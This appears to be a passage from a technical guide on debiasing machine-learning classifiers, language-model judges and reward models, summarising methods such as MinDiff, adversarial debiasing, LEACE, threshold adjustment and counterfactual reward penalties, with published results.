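Prost and colleagues set l to 0.1. An earlier Google method penalised the correlation between score and group instead, which can miss large differences between the groups' scores. Suppose harmless comments about group A all score 0.3, while half of those about group B score 0.1 and the other half 0.5. Both averages are 0.3, so the correlation is zero. But with a threshold of 0.4, the filter wrongly flags half of the comments about group B and none of those about group A. The MMD is 1.46, compared with 0 for identical distributions.

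The researchers compared the two penalties on American census data, where the task is to predict who earns over $50,000. Without a penalty, the classifier was 84.5% accurate and its false positive rates for men and women differed by 12 percentage points. MMD cut that difference to less than 1 point and kept accuracy above 83%, while the correlation penalty never got it below 2 points. In one of Google's production classifiers, the false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that get the bad outcome) was 5.22 times as high for the protected group as for the majority with the correlation penalty, and still 2.82 times as high with MMD.

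MinDiff needs group labels for only part of the training data and none once the classifier is in use. It is a better choice than counterfactual pairs when group membership affects the whole text, as with dialect. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) applies MinDiff to more than two groups by matching each group's score distribution to the overall distribution.

### Training against an adversary

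Adversarial debiasing replaces the fixed measure of distance with a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the group from the classifier's output. In Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), each training step moves the classifier's weights against

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

L_P is the classifier's prediction loss and L_A is the adversary's. The first term updates the classifier to make its predictions more accurate. The second, the projection of ∇L_P onto ∇L_A, cancels any part of that update that would also help the adversary. The third, scaled by α, makes the adversary's predictions worse.

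The adversary's inputs determine which kind of fairness the method aims for. If the adversary receives only the classifier's output, the goal is demographic parity. If it also receives the true label, the output helps it predict group membership only by adding information that the label doesn't provide, so the goal is equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues tried the second version on the same census task.

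| Error | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners classified as high earners | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners classified as low earners | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Both gaps almost vanished, and accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But the classifier identified 327 of the 590 high-earning women, only two more than before. The gap in the second row closed because the classifier missed more high-earning men. Equalized odds allows this, since it requires equal error rates but not lower ones. If a bank used these predictions to approve loans, creditworthy women would gain almost nothing.

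A small simulation in the same paper shows how this method can disagree with a counterfactual test. Belonging to a group (r = 1) raised a feature u by 1 on average. An ordinary classifier learned a logit of about 0.7u + 0.7r. With an adversary for demographic parity, it learned about 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, which subtracts the group's effect on u. If u changes along with r, as Kusner and colleagues' definition requires, the two effects cancel. But if a tester changes only r from 0 to 1, the logit falls by 0.6, nearly as large a change as the ordinary classifier's increase of 0.7.

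Adversarial training is also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues prove that it reaches the fairness goal under certain conditions, but acknowledge that neural networks usually don't meet them. Their first attempts at equalized odds often came closer to demographic parity, and they had to increase α gradually to fix this. They call the method "hard to get right and often touchy". MinDiff is therefore the safer first choice for two groups. An adversary is more useful for a continuous attribute such as age, because it can predict a number as easily as a category.

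### Setting a limit on the gap

With both methods, the developer picks a penalty weight and finds out afterwards how large a gap remains. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, let the developer choose the largest acceptable gap, ε. For equalized odds, the problem is to minimise the classifier's error subject to

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y)| ≤ ε, for every group a and label y

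The method sets a penalty for breaking each limit. It trains a classifier, raises the penalty for each limit the classifier breaks, and trains another with the new penalties. Each round is ordinary training on weighted examples, so the method works with decision trees and other classifiers that adversarial debiasing can't train.

Suppose the goal is demographic parity between two groups of equal size, and the classifier shortlists too many people from group A. The method might add 0.2 to the penalty for shortlisting anyone in group A and subtract 0.2 for group B. Rejecting a qualified member of group A then counts as 0.8 of a mistake, and shortlisting an unqualified member counts as 1.2. The weights are reversed for group B. The next classifier will therefore tend to shortlist fewer people from group A and more from group B.

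The final system contains classifiers from many rounds and picks one at random for each decision. This gives a better balance of accuracy and fairness, but the same CV can get different decisions at different times, so a counterfactual test has to allow for that. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a single-classifier version, but it becomes impractical with more than two groups.

The method generally matched or beat the alternatives on four datasets about income, reoffending, law exams and occupations, and it usually reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy. It is the natural choice when the written fairness rule sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum difference of 3 percentage points. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to classifiers with more than two categories.

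### Improving the results for the worst group

A developer who doesn't want equality at the cost of worse results can train on the worst group's loss instead. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise

max over groups g of the average loss in group g

If three groups have losses of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, only the first affects the training objective until it drops to the level of the second. The objective doesn't force the groups to have equal losses, and making the better-off groups worse doesn't improve it.

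The researchers defined each group by pairing an attribute with a label. In a set of 162,770 celebrity photos, for example, the smallest group was 1,387 blond men, and a network that learned to associate blond hair with women classified them poorly. The table shows accuracy on the worst group in three tasks.

| Task | Ordinary training | Worst-group training | Ordinary, stopped early | Worst-group, stopped early |
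|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, grouped by sex | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, grouped by use of negation | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |
| Type of bird, grouped by background | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

With the usual settings, the new objective did not improve worst-group accuracy on the hair-colour task and barely improved it on the sentence task. Large networks can memorise their training data, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves the objective little to improve. Stopping training early prevented this. A strong penalty on large weights also prevented it, except in the sentence task. When both methods were stopped early, average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points lower with the new objective than with ordinary training.

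Only the hair-colour task involves a sensitive attribute, but the lesson about memorisation applies to any large classifier. Worst-group training suits a filter that performs very badly on one small group, if the developer has enough labelled examples of that group to test the retrained filter on new data.

### Attributes that survive removal

Some developers attach the adversary to the network's internal representation of a text instead of its final output. If the representation contains no information about the group, no decision based on it can depend on the group. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested this approach by training networks to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user, with an adversary that predicted the race, gender or age of the tweet's author. Each attribute had two equally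 common values, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% during training, which suggested complete success. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the final representations.

| Task | Attribute | Accuracy of new classifier, no adversary in training | Accuracy of new classifier, adversary in training |
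|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary had removed some of the information about race but very little about gender or age. The new classifier was even more accurate on tweets from outside the training data, identifying race in the sentiment task 59.7% of the time. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once all removed more of this information, but none removed all of it. This is probably because the network learns to defeat the adversary it trains against, and a new classifier can find patterns that adversary missed. An adversary's low accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the attribute has been removed.

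Leakage doesn't prove that the decisions are biased, because the last part of the network may ignore the leaked information. The output still needs to be tested. But another classifier trained on the same representation may use that information.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that removes an attribute with a formula instead of a contest between networks. For a representation x with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the edited version is

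x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula first rescales the representation so that it varies equally in every direction. P then keeps only the part along the direction in which the two groups' averages differ. Finally, the formula undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result from the original representation. Both groups then have the same average, so no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess. Of the linear edits that achieve this, this one changes the representation least. The developer needs group labels to calculate the formula but not to apply it to new texts.

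The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose a feature is 0 for everyone in one group, while in the other it is −1 for half the members and +1 for the rest. Both averages are 0, so LEACE doesn't change the feature, but a network that squares it can identify the group every time. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to calculate the formula.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the group and the correct label are associated, a representation can't hide the group both overall and among people with the same label without losing all its linear information about the label. In the earlier example of job applicants, half of group A and a fifth of group B were qualified. Suppose a score is 2 points higher on average for qualified people and reveals nothing else about the group. Group A's average is then 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6 points higher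 than group B's. LEACE has to remove that difference, so if the 2-point gap between qualified and unqualified people survives, qualified members of group A will score 0.6 points lower on average than qualified members of group B.

He and colleagues found this kind of leakage in chest X-rays, where they trained a classifier to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, an attack on the whole dataset predicted tubes less well than the diagnosis alone would have, so the removal appeared to have worked. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, the attack could still detect the tube. The researchers' version, TC-LEACE, removes the average difference separately for each diagnosis and recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost. They study privacy, but a developer concerned with fairness has the same choice between LEACE, which corresponds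 roughly to demographic parity, and TC-LEACE, which corresponds roughly to equalized odds.

### When the labels are biased

If raters marked harmless tweets in African American English as toxic, MinDiff excludes those tweets from the harmless examples it compares, and the classifier still learns to label them toxic.

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested several automated remedies on 86,000 labelled tweets. In the first, called debiased training, they trained the main classifier together with a simple one that saw only an estimate of the tweet's dialect, so that the main classifier would learn what dialect couldn't explain. They then discarded the simple one. Other remedies kept only a third of the training data, for example the tweets that were hardest for an earlier classifier. The researchers skipped adversarial training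 because a previous study had found that it improved fairness only slightly.

| Training | Harmless tweets in the dialect flagged | Tweets by Black authors flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
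| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

The last two columns come from a separate set of tweets whose authors reported their race. Debiased training reduced the gap between Black and white authors from 5.4 percentage points to 5.1, which was no better than training on a random third of the data, which reduced it to 5.0. Training on the hardest tweets reduced dialect bias but left the gap between authors at 5.3.

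A version aimed at swear words had more effect, cutting the false positive rate for tweets with swearing from 65% to 44%. But overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and the classifier wrongly flagged more harmless tweets that mentioned a minority group.

The best results came from correcting the labels. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 translate the dialect tweets labelled "toxic" into mainstream English. If a classifier rated the translation harmless, they changed the tweet's label to "non-toxic". This changed 954 of 8,260 labels and cut the gap between authors to 3.7 points. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes, they agreed with 84% on average.

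This is a promising proof of concept. The procedure only changes labels from "toxic" to "non-toxic", so it would make a classifier flag fewer dialect tweets even if some of the original labels were right. The test labels contain the same human errors, so it is hard to tell how much real abuse the new classifier misses. Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice and recommend human translations and raters who speak the dialect.

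### Adjusting thresholds after training

A simple alternative to all of these methods is to train the most accurate classifier possible and then give each group its own threshold. The decision for a member of group s is positive when the score R is at least the group's threshold tₛ. The developer picks the thresholds that minimise error while keeping the groups' true positive rates, and their false positive rates, within a chosen distance r of each other.

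Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared threshold adjustment with five fairness methods, including Agarwal and colleagues' reductions. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from the American census. On each dataset, they took the most accurate model and adjusted its thresholds. At every level of fairness, the adjusted model matched or beat the accuracy of all the others, within the margin of error. Threshold adjustment was also much faster, since the main version of reductions took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

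Agarwal and colleagues found that threshold adjustment sometimes made more errors than their method. Cruz and Hardt blame two common flaws in such comparisons. Researchers usually hold threshold adjustment to exact equality but allow other methods a small gap, and the methods often start from models of different quality. To correct the second flaw, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" each fair model by choosing the thresholds that give the best accuracy regardless of fairness. This recovers the underlying unconstrained model, so they can compare the methods from the same starting model.

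This is strong evidence for decisions based on tabular data, but it doesn't settle the question for text. The theory requires near-optimal scores, which modern methods can probably achieve on large census tables. Cruz and Hardt didn't test text or images, nor did they test MinDiff, adversarial debiasing or worst-group training. They also acknowledge that other researchers have constructed theoretical cases where the threshold method fails. On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate starting model came from a fairness method, so such methods can still help by producing better scores.

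The operator also has to know each person's group at the moment of decision. A comment filter can detect a group word but usually has to guess the author's race. A classifier with separate thresholds can also fail a counterfactual test by design. If the threshold is 0.5 for group A and 0.4 for group B, an applicant who scores 0.45 gets the job only as a member of group B. An American employer would need legal advice before using separate thresholds, because the decision depends directly on the protected attribute. Adjusting thresholds doesn't help when another system uses the raw scores.

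*BiasGuard* (Cohen-Inger, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to correct a classifier's predictions after training. The program first runs a counterfactual test, changing a person's recorded group and checking whether the decision flips. If it does, the program generates artificial people from the other group who otherwise resemble that person, and averages their predicted probabilities with the person's own. The paper reports a 31% improvement in fairness with a 0.09% loss of accuracy. However, if the classifier doesn't use the group as an input, the decision never flips and the program corrects nothing, even if a postcode reveals the group.

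*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) gives some idea of the trade-offs in practice, using 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. The disparate-impact ratio is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's, so a ratio of 1 means demographic parity. American employment guidelines use 0.8 as a rule of thumb for hiring.

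| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |
| With reweighing | 0.011 lower than before | 0.85 |

Reweighing weights each training example to remove the statistical link between group and label. Alcarva's abstract doesn't name the models behind the last two rows. The adversarial result's AUC of 0.765 is higher than logistic regression's, so it probably came from a more complex model. If that was the neural network, debiasing lowered AUC by 0.027. In that case, reweighing achieved a slightly better ratio with less than half the loss in AUC, and it is far easier to train.

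The ratio doesn't show whether the lender approved the applicants who would have repaid. Even so, the study supports trying the simple remedies first. A team considering an adversary should compare it with reweighing and, where the law and the data allow, with separate thresholds.

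## Reducing bias in language-model judges and reward models

Separate thresholds can't correct a reward model's raw scores, so developers have to change the reward model or how training uses its scores. With language-model judges, an operator can also adjust the verdicts afterwards.

Most research on bias in language-model judges and reward models concerns the form of an answer, such as its length, its position in a comparison or its use of jargon. Much less concerns demographic bias, where the verdict depends on a sensitive attribute. The two need different targets. A judge should match people's preferences about form rather than have none, because people often have good reasons to prefer a longer answer or one with a list. A sensitive attribute should usually make no difference to the verdict. Training a judge to mark down jargon can improve it, but training it to mark down text that says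 "I am a woman" would create a new bias.

### Twelve biases in one benchmark

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which tests judges for ten biases of form and two demographic biases, gender and race. Each test contains a question and two answers, one of which people preferred. The researchers add a cue that shouldn't matter and check whether the judge's verdict changes.

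For most biases of form, a language model rewrites both answers so that the worse one shows more of the feature and the better one less. For gender and race, the researchers put a statement such as "I am a woman" in front of the better answer and leave the worse one alone. They then calculate

Bias sensitivity rate = (pairs judged correctly before the cue but wrongly after it) / (pairs judged correctly before the cue)

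If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right and the cue makes it get 12 of those 80 wrong, the rate is 15%.

The table gives the rates, in percent, for four of the 18 judges tested in the benchmark. Two are language models that write their verdicts (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini), and two are reward models that give each answer a score (Skywork V2 and Tulu 3). All four date from 2025.

| Bias | Cue | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Skywork V2 | Tulu 3 |
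|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Worse answer is longer | 11.2 | 30.5 | 12.5 | 30.8 |
| Authority | Worse answer cites authorities | 3.1 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Beauty | Worse answer has attractive formatting | 22.1 | 13.7 | 22.2 | 40.4 |
| Assertiveness | Worse answer sounds more confident | 5.9 | 10.3 | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| Sycophancy | Worse answer flatters or agrees with the user | 8.1 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 20.5 |
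| Sentiment | Worse answer has an emotional tone | 5.5 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 12.4 |
| Concreteness | Worse answer has more specific details | 1.7 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 14.8 |
| Bandwagon | A note claims most people prefer the worse answer | 19.5 | 8.8 | – | – |
| Superficial reflection | "Wait, let me think" appears before the worse answer | 11.9 | 8.5 | – | – |
| Position | Worse answer comes first | 9.6 | 9.1 | – | – |
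| Gender | Better answer states a gender | 10.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 33.5 |
| Race | Better answer states a race | 12.7 | 25.5 | 18.0 | 55.0 |

The dashes mark tests that need both answers in one prompt, which reward models never receive. Across all 18 judges, the reward models were more sensitive to the demographic cues, averaging 26% for gender and 32% for race, compared with 18% and 24% for the judges that write verdicts. Zhou and colleagues found that models that reason before answering were less affected by biases overall, but o4-mini, one of these models, still changed a quarter of its correct verdicts after a statement of race.

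The demographic rates are hard to interpret because the test compares answers with and without a demographic statement, not one group with another. A judge that marks down every irrelevant sentence, such as "I am black" at the start of an answer about decimals, would get a high rate while treating all groups alike. The test can also miss real bias, because the statement is always on the answer that the judge should choose. Kumar and colleagues' reward model from the legal advice forum, which strongly preferred "I am a woman" to no statement, would probably do well on this test. A better test would put "I am a woman" and "I am a man" in front of the same answer.

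The researchers also discarded pairs when another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, disagreed with the human preference with the cue in place. This cut the race test from 500 pairs to 297. If Gemini itself reacts to statements of race, the filter removed some of the pairs most likely to reveal the bias.

### Training judges on misleading answers

Zhou and colleagues then trained judges not to rely on the cues. For most of the biases, including gender and race, they used GPT-4o to write additional bad answers to questions from an existing preference dataset. These answers contain errors but display the cue, so a judge that relies on the cue will pick the wrong answer.

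A judge that writes its verdicts first learns from 100 worked examples per bias. Reinforcement learning then gives it 1 point for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and deducts half a point if the verdict is in the wrong format. A reward model trains on a loss that compares the good answer with all the bad ones at once:

Loss = −ln [e^(s⁺/T) / (e^(s⁺/T) + e^(s⁻/T) + Σᵢ e^(sᵢ/T))]

Here s⁺ is the good answer's score, s⁻ is the original bad answer's score, and the sᵢ are the scores of the bad answers with cues. T controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. With T = 1, a good answer that scores 2 and a bad one that scores 0 give a loss of 0.13. Adding a bad answer with cues that scores 2.5 raises the loss to 1.02, and training then mainly pushes that answer's score down and the good answer's score up.

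These are the results, in percent, for judges based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. JudgeBench is a general test of judging ability.

| Judge | Training | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes verdicts | Ordinary | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 53.4 |
| Writes verdicts | With misleading answers | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 49.7 |
| Gives scores | Ordinary | 30.4 | 74.3 | 58.4 | 62.3 |
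| Gives scores | With misleading answers | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 58.3 |

Bias sensitivity fell by roughly half for the verdict-writing judge and by 60% for the scoring judge. Both lost about 4 points on JudgeBench. On three other general tests, changes ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 3.8. Adding more misleading examples didn't help. With four times as many, the verdict-writing judge's bias sensitivity was 11.9%, and its result on one general test dropped from 60.7% to 53.2%.

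The accuracy columns suggest that the judges did not learn to ignore the cues. A judge that ignored them would be about equally accurate with and without cues, but the retrained judges were 5 points more accurate with them. They may have learned to treat a cue as a sign of a bad answer. That would raise accuracy on most of the form tests, where the cue is on the worse answer.

The training data put statements of gender or race on bad answers, so a judge could learn to mark down answers that contain them. It would then do worse on the benchmark's gender and race tests, where the statements appear on good answers, and would treat real people who mention their group less fairly. The paper reports only an overall average after training, so either demographic bias could have risen while the average fell. A safer training set would put each group's statement on good and bad answers equally often,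 so that the statement doesn't predict answer quality.

### Fine-tuning against particular habits

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied only form, but they measured how strongly people share a judge's preference, which JudgeBiasBench does not. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of answers using Reber and colleagues' double rewrite and asked three people to judge each pair.

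The four reward models were all trained on the same public preference dataset. In a sample of 2,500 examples, when only one answer had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. They chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. The reward models amplified such patterns. On the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

To correct this, the researchers selected training pairs in which neither answer had the feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature, then trained the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. One version was trained on 500 such pairs for each of length, jargon and vagueness. It chose the longer answer 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the rate fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. For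 vagueness, it fell from about 61% to 38.5%. The average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, dropped by about 0.9%.

A reward model can match people's average preference and still disagree with them on individual pairs. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on each feature separately, disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. For length it fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0, so the models may not have become better at telling useful length from padding.

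For lists and sycophancy, disagreement rose by about 4 or 5 points, although these changes could be due to chance. The reward models had already chosen lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. The training can only weaken a preference, so it moved the models further from people's choices. A developer should therefore check that a reward model overvalues a feature before training against it. This check matters at least as much for demographic bias, since Kumar and colleagues found that reward models trained on different data favoured different groups.

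### Finding the features before training against them

Both of these methods start from a list of biases. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first tries to identify what a particular reward model responds to. It trains a separate language model, the explainer, to compare two answers and describe the features that led the reward model to score one higher.

The explainer first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. It then proposes many features for each pair of answers, and the researchers test each feature in two ways. Adding it to the lower-scoring answer should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. A feature must pass both tests because the rewriter might also tidy the answer by accident, which would help almost any feature pass the first test but not the second. The researchers then train the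 explainer to prefer features that passed both tests over ones that didn't.

For one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. Across three reward models and three sizes of explainer, the share that passed ranged from 38% to 48%. More than half of the proposals failed at least one test, so a developer should test a proposed feature before acting on it.

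To reduce the bias, He and colleagues keep the features that seem unrelated to quality and add each one to rejected answers in human preference data. The reward model then trains on

Loss = −ln σ(R(preferred answer) − R(rejected answer with the feature))

where σ is the sigmoid function and R is the reward. The paper reports that this made reward models harder to exploit and largely preserved their general ability.

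The method could in principle find a demographic bias that nobody had listed. It is much more likely to find biases about the form of an answer, because it compares two answers to the same question, and these seldom differ in the group they refer to. The explainer's training data also included examples chosen for superficial features, such as pairs from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. A developer looking for demographic bias would do better to use pairs that differ in group words, names or dialect. The developer would also need to change the final step, because adding a group's dialect only to rejected answers would teach the reward model to score that dialect lower.

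### A reward model that favours white and male prompts

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* provides the most direct evidence on demographic bias, using the same Skywork V2 reward model as the table above. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored each answer twice, once with its original prompt and once with the version naming the other group. They kept only answers without group words that would need swapping, so the answer text was identical both times.

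| | Race (white minus Black prompt) | Gender (male minus female prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in score | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Answers scoring higher under the white or male prompt | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average difference, answers written for the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Average difference, answers written for the Black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

Averaging the last two rows gives the general bonus for white and male prompts, about 0.24 regardless of which prompt the answer was written for. Half the difference between the rows is the extra reward an answer gets under the prompt it was written for, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. None of these answers named a group that the swap would change, so the reward model was responding to subtler differences in content or tone.

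The flat bonus cancels out in GRPO, but it would still matter if a developer kept only answers above a fixed score as training data, because answers to prompts about women or Black people would miss the cut-off more often.

Cancelling the bonus is harder when the aim is to compare the two groups. Most reward models train on the loss

−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Both scores belong to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to every score for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so nothing in the training makes scores for different prompts comparable. An average of 4 on one prompt and 5 on another doesn't show that the second set of answers is better.

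### Four ways to compare the answers

The researchers left the reward model unchanged and tried four changes to the language model's training. The simplest, response matching, is the penalty on next-word probabilities that worked for multiple-choice questions but not for longer answers. The other three use rewards. Let x and x′ be the two versions of a prompt, y and y′ answers to them, and swap(y) the answer y with its group words exchanged.

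Reward symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts and uses the average:

½ [r(x, y) + r(x′, swap(y))]

Averaging lowers the score of an answer that does well only under its own prompt. But it doesn't penalise the gap between scores, so an answer that scores 10 and 2 still ranks above one that scores 5 and 5.

Reward expectation matching adds a penalty on the difference between the two prompts' average rewards, μ and μ′:

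½ (μ − μ′)²

Penalizing differences in raw scores can make the model's answers worse when the reward model is biased. Suppose the model answers the female and male prompts equally well, but the reward model adds a point to every answer to the male prompt. If the average score is 4 for the female prompt and 5 for the male prompt, the penalty is 0.5, and training can reduce it by making the answers to the male prompt worse.

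Transformed reward expectation matching, the method already described as the best for longer answers, avoids this by scoring both sets under one prompt at a time:

½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, swap(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, swap(y))])²

E is the average over many answers. In the example, both sets average 4 under the female prompt and 5 under the male prompt, so the penalty is zero. If the answers to the male prompt really were better, they would still score higher after the swap, and the penalty would remain.

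Training applies this penalty as a small correction to each answer's reward. If one set averages 1 point higher than the other, an answer 2 points above the rest of the higher-scoring set loses 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2 points for that comparison. The developer chooses the factor of 0.1.

The penalty is only appropriate when the two versions deserve the same answer, so the researchers had a language model label all 2,582 pairs of prompts. It judged that the group shouldn't affect the answer in 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, and should affect it in 379, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. In the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, it judged that the answers could reasonably be the same or different. The main experiments trained only on pairs in the first category.

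### What the new training changed

At the start, the reward model gave almost equal scores to answers written for one group and swapped answers written for the other. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more helpful but widened the difference between their scores. It also lowered all four of the judges' fairness ratings and produced the largest gap in yes-or-no decisions about people. The transformed method kept the difference in reward between 0.41 and 0.97 points for the four groups, which is smaller than after ordinary training but well above the starting level.

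Each method typically failed in a different way. With response matching, a white person who asked how to reach a savings goal got general advice, while a Black person who asked the same question was told about Black-led financial institutions and churches. Reward symmetrization added whole paragraphs about identity, possibly because such text scores well under both prompts. Plain reward expectation matching still changed the substance of some answers. The transformed method's remaining problems were mostly disclaimers and unnecessary comments.

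BBQ, the multiple-choice stereotype benchmark, showed almost none of this. The model looked less biased on BBQ after every kind of training, including ordinary training, even as its longer answers got worse.

The evidence from longer answers also has a weakness, because language models gave the ratings. Each of the three judges was given one answer and had to predict how it would have rated that answer if the prompt had named the other group. All three gave the same rating 81% of the time, but most ratings were near the top of the scale, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging over many answers reduces random errors but not a bias that all three judges share. A smaller study with human raters would help show how much fairer the answers are.

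A second experiment added prompts on which the group should matter but still applied the penalty only to the other pairs. Ordinary training worsened the answers to these prompts, while the transformed method kept them near their original quality. However, the transformed method left the gap in yes-or-no decisions as large as ordinary training did. The model also got fewer multiple-choice questions right when the correct answer required distinguishing between groups.

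Doubling the penalty in the main experiment shrank the yes-or-no gap but also lowered helpfulness and the judges' ratings, so it doesn't look like a solution. The swapping program changes words such as "she", "father" and "Black" but not names, so the penalty may miss bias that depends on a name.

### Building fairness into the reward model

All four methods leave the reward model biased, so the next developer who uses it has to correct for the bias again. Retraining the reward model avoids this. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that makes the model's internal representation independent of an irrelevant attribute, which can be demographic. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models under demographic parity, equalized odds or counterfactual fairness. It also proves a limit on how much less fair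 a language model trained on those rewards can become.

Elazar and Goldberg found that an attribute can survive an attempt to remove it, so a developer should test the finished reward model with prompt swaps. The choice of constraint also matters, because demographic parity could equalise the average rewards of two groups and still leave a bonus for stereotyped answers within each group. That bonus is the part of the bias that GRPO passes on to the language model.

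Retraining the reward model seems the better first step for a developer who controls it, because one correction covers every later use. The transformed method is useful when the reward model belongs to someone else. A developer can also combine the two, since a fairer reward model would leave less for the penalty to correct.

### Correcting a judge without retraining it

An operator who uses a judge through a company's API usually can't retrain it. An easy alternative for explicit group words is to score the original text and the swapped text and use the average for both, as reward symmetrization does during training. Both texts then get the same score, apart from any random variation in the judge. Averaging doubles the cost of judging and doesn't reduce bias related to dialect or topic. It is also wrong for asymmetric pairs.

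Another low-effort option is to tell the judge to look for bias and reconsider its verdict. Related instructions gave discouraging results in the contact-centre study and in Wang, Phan and colleagues' tests. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a separate model, a reasoning-based bias detector, to look for bias. The detector can work with a judge whose weights are secret, but it is also automated, so the operator has to validate it for each group as well.

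*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a statistical correction called CallM. It requires the judge's confidence in each verdict and a set of comparisons that people have already labelled. The method looks for groups of comparisons in which the judge's confidence doesn't match people's choices. For a group g and a range of confidence I, the error is

|E[Y − f(X) | X is in g, f(X) is in I]|

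where f(X) is the judge's confidence that the first answer is better, and Y is 1 if people preferred it and 0 if they didn't. The bias for the group is the largest such error over all the ranges.

Multicalibration adjusts a judge's confidence until the average error is small in each of many overlapping groups of comparisons. One group might contain the comparisons in which the first answer is much longer and the judge is 70 to 80% confident in it. If the judge's confidence in this group averages 75% but people prefer the first answer only 60% of the time, the error is 15 percentage points. The correction lowers the confidence to about 60%, which leaves the verdicts unchanged. If people preferred the first answer only 45% of the time, the correction would reverse the verdicts.

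The method can also protect groups that nobody has named. It uses a numerical representation of the text, and it protects a group if that representation captures the pattern of the judge's mistakes, even if it doesn't identify who belongs to the group. If the representation captures neither the pattern of mistakes nor group membership, protection isn't guaranteed.

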